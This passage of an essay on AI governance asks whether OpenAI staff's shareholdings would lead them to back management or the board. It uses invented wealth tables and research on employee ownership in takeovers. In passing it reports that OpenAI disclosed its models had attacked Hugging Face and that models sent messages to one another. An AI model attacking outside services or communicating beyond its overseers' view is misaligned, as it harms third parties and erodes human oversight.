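Employees could also become independent of the share price by giving equity away. Kokotajlo was ready to forfeit his, and others have put shares into donor-advised funds. Donors no longer gain personally when the price of those shares rises, but if the fund keeps them, the amount that reaches charity still depends on OpenAI's valuation. A donor who cares about the charity may therefore dislike a board decision that lowers the valuation. Donating also uses up money that could have made the donor financially independent.

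A few senior people who can explain what a model did in testing, or run a research team after a resignation, could help a board more than a petition signed by hundreds of employees. Even one well-informed employee with $30 million in the bank might be enough support, if that person still works at the company.

People who have left can help in other ways. The former employees who opposed the restructuring in April 2025 got much of what they wanted a month later, when OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Their opposition was at most a small part of the reason, since the attorneys general had the legal power to object. Some former employees may also return as directors of the Foundation, as Paul Christiano has. The agreements with the attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and former staff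 who understand the technology are natural candidates for such seats.

But former employees lose access to current information. Someone who resigned in 2024 could have advised the board on overseeing a research company, but could not have warned the board in May 2026 about the models' messages to one another.

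## Shares still held: do they tie staff to management?

An employee who has sold $10 million of OpenAI shares can manage without the salary, but may still own more stock than they have sold. Some people therefore doubt that rich employees would ever help a board, because a board that halts a release or dismisses a chief executive may well lower the valuation, and staff who hold shares would lose money. If so, staff with shares will side with management.

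The events of November 2023 seem to fit this argument. But the argument holds only if the loss is large enough to change what a person does, and if the board is a bigger danger to the share price than management is.

### What a board decision would cost three people

A hypothetical employee has sold $10 million of shares, kept the cash and still holds shares worth $20 million. The board decides to delay a new model, and everyone expects the share price to fall by a fifth. The table compares this employee with a new hire six months into a $4 million grant and with a former employee who has sold half of their shares.

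| $ million, invented figures | Cash | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Loss | Loss as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving employee | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 13% |
| New hire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| Former employee | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10% |

The long-serving employee loses five times as much money as the new hire, but a smaller fraction of what they have. The new hire can avoid most of the loss if a rival offers stock worth what the unvested shares were worth before the delay. They would then lose only $100,000, on their vested shares. The long-serving employee loses $4 million whether they stay or go, and can recover it only if the board reverses its decision.

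The former employee has a similar problem but cannot threaten to quit. They can support the board openly at little risk, because no manager can withhold a grant from them. If they now work for a rival and own its stock, a delay at OpenAI might make them richer overall.

Selling more shares before the decision shrinks the long-serving employee's loss.

| Sold so far ($ million) | Still held ($ million) | Loss ($ million) | Loss as part of the total |
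|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 7% |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 3% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the employee thinks the board is right and would give up $1.5 million to see the delay go ahead. With $20 million in shares, they would still prefer the board to back down, because the delay would cost them $4 million. They would support the delay if they held less than $7.5 million, which would mean selling over $12.5 million more. But they would have to sell before the price fell, and OpenAI decides when staff can sell, so they could not reduce their holding in the middle of a dispute.

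The loss also depends on how long the price stays low. If the delay lasts six months and the price recovers before the employee can next sell, the loss is only on paper. The same delay just before a tender offer could cost the employee the full $4 million.

Employees also may not act on their preferences. One person's open support might raise the board's chance of success by one percentage point. For the long-serving employee, that would mean an expected loss of $40,000 in share value. If supporting the board also brings a 10% chance of missing a $1 million top-up grant, the expected cost rises by another $100,000. Management's control over future grants could therefore matter more to this employee than the $20 million of shares, and management would keep that control even if the employee sold the shares.

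### When management endangers the share price

The second premise is that the board is the one likely to lower the valuation. The 2023 revolt supports this in the case of a sudden and unexplained dismissal, since some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero at the time. There is much less evidence about how halting a release would affect the valuation. OpenAI's valuation has kept rising despite the two delays that the safety and security committee formally requested, but the delays may have been too short to matter to investors.

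The valuation can also fall short of expectations without any action by the board. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that OpenAI first sought $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the long-serving employee's shares, worth $20 million at the price investors paid, would have been worth $22.4 million. The $2.4 million difference is more than half of what the imagined delay would cost.

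Management's spending is a larger risk. OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites. Its annualized net revenue was $50 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They may prove wise if revenue keeps growing by 77% a year, its rate over the previous 12 months. If growth stalls, they could hurt shareholders far more than a delayed model would. A board that questioned them would then be protecting the staff's wealth.

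Conflicts of interest could also reduce the value of employees' shares. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the planned listing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. No one has shown that these dealings cost OpenAI money. Even if a company worth $1.25 trillion overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, an employee with $20 million of shares would lose only about $16,000. Employees could lose more if the dealings made investors distrust the company's managers.

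A dangerous release could hurt shareholders much more than a delay. Suppose that delaying a model would certainly cut the share price by a fifth, while releasing it now risks an accident that would cut the price by four-fifths. A shareholder who considers only the expected value of the shares should prefer the delay if the chance of an accident is above 25%. A more cautious shareholder should prefer it at a lower chance. If every halving of wealth is equally painful, an employee with $10 million in cash and $20 million in shares should prefer the delay above about 19%, and one whose only wealth is $20 million in shares should prefer it above about 14%.

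Unsold shares can therefore lead employees to side with the board. An employee with all their money in one company has more reason than a diversified investor to fear anything that could ruin it. Cash from past share sales makes a delay easier for employees to bear, but it also makes an accident less frightening.

So far, though, investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI for safety failures. Its valuation rose by almost half between August and November 2026, in the months after it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. An employee who looked only at the share price could conclude that delays hurt the value of their shares more than accidents do, but that conclusion would be based only on accidents the company survived.

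The third step, that employees who stand to lose money will side with management, does not always hold either. The employees who told Mills that their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release probably included shareholders, since OpenAI and Anthropic both pay staff partly in equity. Sutskever held one of the largest stakes in OpenAI when he voted to dismiss Altman.

### Whose side staff take in takeovers

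Economists have studied for decades how employees with shares behave when an outsider tries to take over their company. They mostly find that these employees help the managers. The employees usually do so for reasons other than the share price, since a hostile buyer normally offers shareholders more than the market price.

*Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) explains the alliance with a mathematical model. Managers who own little of the company but enjoy running it have reason to pay workers generously and supervise them lightly, because other shareholders bear most of the cost. A buyer with a controlling stake would bear much more of it, and so would cut pay and supervise more strictly. Workers therefore prefer to keep their current managers.

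Suppose workers own 10% of a company, and a buyer would raise its value by $100 million by cutting their pay by $100 million. The workers would gain $10 million as shareholders but lose $100 million as employees. They will sell their shares only if the buyer pays them $100 million more than the shares are worth under the present managers. That would use up the entire gain from the takeover, so the bid is not worth making. In this model, workers use their shares to resist a takeover that would cut their pay.

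American managers used this defence. Under a Delaware law of 1987, someone who bought more than 15% of a company normally had to wait three years to complete a takeover, unless they acquired 85% of its shares. An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), which holds company stock for the staff, could block a quick takeover with as little as 15%. Pagano and Volpin write that the camera maker Polaroid was the first to do this, when Shamrock Holdings bid for it. In 1999 the fashion company Gucci created a plan to resist its competitor LVMH, and its workers agreed to put their severance fund into Gucci stock.

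Employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) seem to help managers resist takeovers. Chaplinsky and Niehaus (1994), in *The Role of ESOPs in Takeover Contests*, compared takeover targets with and without ESOPs and found that the plans strongly deterred takeovers. Plans adopted under takeover pressure did not significantly reduce shareholders' wealth on average, but share prices fell when the plan gave managers and staff a larger stake or came with other defences. Bhagat and Jefferis, in *Voting power in the proxy process*, found that the votes held by employee plans were important in deciding whether a company adopted takeover defences proposed by its managers. Shareholders lost money when companies adopted these defences.

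Rauh (2004), in *Pensions, corporate finance, and public policy*, tested whether managers encouraged employees to hold company stock in their pension accounts as a defence against takeovers. In the mid-1990s Delaware's courts upheld the poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase very expensive by diluting the buyer's stake. Managers of companies incorporated there then had less need of friendly votes from their staff. If they had been encouraging employee ownership for protection, it should have fallen after the rulings, and it did, by up to 1.7 percentage points. In other work that Pagano and Volpin cite, Rauh estimated that each additional 1% of a company owned by its staff lowered the chance of a takeover by up to two percentage points.

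These results show that managers expected staff to support them, but the votes cast are a poor guide to what employees think. Park (2014), in *Company Stock in Defined Contribution Plans*, examined 72,560 proposals that American managers put to shareholders between 2003 and 2012. Managers won slightly more support at companies where staff owned more stock through pension plans. An increase of one standard deviation in staff ownership raised the vote in favour by 0.1 percentage points across all management proposals, and by almost one point on proposals about how often shareholders should vote on executive pay. But trustees appointed by management cast many of the votes for employees' shares.

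Park also cites work by Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck for the idea that employees who do vote may back managers at the expense of the share price, because their wages matter more to them than their shares. People who run corporate elections commonly expect employees to side with management. Reuters' *Management Has Advantage in Winning Employee Votes* (2017) covered the investor Bill Ackman's attempt to win three of the ten board seats at ADP, a payroll company. Carl Hagberg, an election inspector, said that a company that narrowly lost a vote could regret having scrapped its staff share plan.

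### Support that managers have to earn

*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* tests whether employees protect managers who waste shareholders' money. Staff who own stock might instead turn against them, since a bad acquisition lowers the value of their shares. They could work less hard, leave, or refuse to help the managers in the next takeover fight.

The study covers 3,778 acquisitions by large American companies between 1996 and 2009. When staff owned at least 5% of the buyer, its share price reacted worse to the announcement. At companies where staff owned that much, managers who overexpanded were also less likely to face a takeover bid within the next three years. So employees seem to have protected managers whose decisions were reducing the value of the employees' own shares.

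Employees supported management mainly where they had something to gain. The weaker share-price reaction was concentrated at companies that treated staff well, paid unusually high wages or had more unionized workforces. It was also concentrated in acquisitions that took the company into new lines of business, which can make jobs safer by reducing the company's risk. Unlike a poison pill, this support is conditional.

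Clark, Philippatos and Shrieves (1997), in *Employee Stock Ownership Plans and Corporate Control*, reached a similar conclusion by sorting share plans by purpose. They found strong support for a "devil's pact" between managers and workers in plans that companies had adopted to resist takeovers. The effects of ordinary share plans were more consistent with higher productivity. Owning shares does not by itself seem to ally workers with management.

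### How a dispute over the mission differs

These studies therefore give little support to the idea that staff back managers to protect the share price. In a typical takeover, employees' shares give them a reason to support the outsider, but most of the evidence suggests that they side with the managers to protect their jobs.

At OpenAI, shares may instead align staff with managers against the board. A board that puts the mission first offers shareholders no premium, and its decisions could cost them money. Managers who want to release a model against the board's wishes would then have the support of both staff and investors. In the takeover model, by contrast, managers and workers combine against outside shareholders. In 2023, executives, employees and investors all pressed the board to reinstate Altman.

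Equity also makes up far more of the pay at OpenAI than it did for the workers in the takeover studies. The average stock award in 2025 was about five times a typical starting salary, so OpenAI's staff have much more reason to care about the share price. That part of the argument is stronger at OpenAI than the research suggests.

However, the main reason employees side with management in the takeover studies, fear of lower pay or stricter supervision, is weaker at OpenAI. Its directors have no obvious reason to impose either. They would still need the same researchers after dismissing a chief executive, and could promise to honour every equity grant. A hostile buyer who plans to profit from lower wages cannot make that promise credibly.

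Shares also give OpenAI's staff much less bargaining power than they gave Polaroid's employees, who could help keep their managers in place by refusing to sell. OpenAI's staff cannot decide who controls the company, because the Foundation appoints the directors and staff could at most affect a vote to remove one. Their power comes mainly from being able to stop work or leave, which employees without shares can also do.

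Pagano and Volpin mention an exception that may be closer to OpenAI's case. When a company might not survive, workers may support the outsider if they expect more secure jobs, even at lower pay. In 2023 many staff thought the board was putting OpenAI's survival at risk, so they had reason to support Altman to protect both their jobs and their equity. If management's spending or a reckless release threatened the company instead, they would have reason to support the directors.

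### Unequal stakes at the top

If the share price fell by a fifth, Greg Brockman would lose about $6 billion of his stake of nearly $30 billion. The hypothetical employee with $20 million would lose $4 million, and someone holding only one average award of $1.5 million would lose $300,000. Brockman would still have about $24 billion, so the loss would not change how he lives, but losing $300,000 could keep a younger colleague from buying a house.

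Brockman also has financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of his family office (the firm that manages Altman's money), then worth $10 million. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), the head of Musk's family office predicted in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Brockman also owns shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that OpenAI has agreed to buy heavily from, and in Helion Energy, a fusion company that Altman has backed.

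Musk's lawyers argued that these interests compromised Brockman's independence, but they were trying to win a case, and the gift is tiny compared with his OpenAI stake. Khaleej Times reported that Brockman was reluctant to call himself loyal to Altman when the lawyers pressed him. His stake gives him a reason to support whoever he thinks will make OpenAI most valuable. That seems to have been Altman for most of the company's history, so outsiders cannot easily tell loyalty from self-interest.

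Altman, by contrast, has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, Bloomberg Government reports. He testified that in the early days he gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple" of the $3.75 million he had donated to the nonprofit. Some long-serving staff may therefore owe part of their wealth to him personally.

A chief executive without shares loses little directly when the price falls. Altman could accept a costly safety delay more easily than Brockman could, but he could also accept a lower share price to keep control of the company. Pagano and Volpin would expect a manager with a small stake and a strong attachment to the job to be especially generous to staff. OpenAI's pay fits that prediction, though competition from Meta and Anthropic explains it at least as well.

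### Whose interests a majority would follow

Every signature on a petition counts equally, but shareholder votes are weighted by the number of shares held. Imagine a company of 4,000 where 50 senior people each hold $100 million in vested equity and 950 long-serving employees each hold $10 million. The other 3,000 are like the new hire, with $500,000 vested and $3.5 million unvested. These newcomers are three-quarters of the staff but own only 9% of the vested equity, while the 50 senior people own 31%.

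Most staff could therefore have different interests from the people who own most of the shares. If the price falls by a fifth, the newcomers mainly lose future pay, which a rival could replace. Their next grants might also contain more shares, since $1 million would buy 25% more stock than before. They have less reason than long-serving staff to fight for the old price, and they are freer to leave.

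Newcomers also know less about the directors and will probably rely on their managers' views. Many of these managers have large holdings and decide who gets promotions and top-up grants. The interests of a few senior shareholders could therefore shape a petition that thousands of less wealthy employees sign. Managers might sometimes side with the board, though. A research leader who thought a model was dangerous could persuade a whole team to support the directors.

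A board could also compensate the newcomers quite cheaply. In the imagined company, each newcomer would lose $700,000 on unvested shares, for a total of $2.1 billion. If the company was worth $1.25 trillion before the fall and $1 trillion after it, new grants of about 0.2% of its stock would cover this loss. Compensating everyone for their vested shares as well would cost another $3.2 billion, and almost a third of that would go to 50 people.
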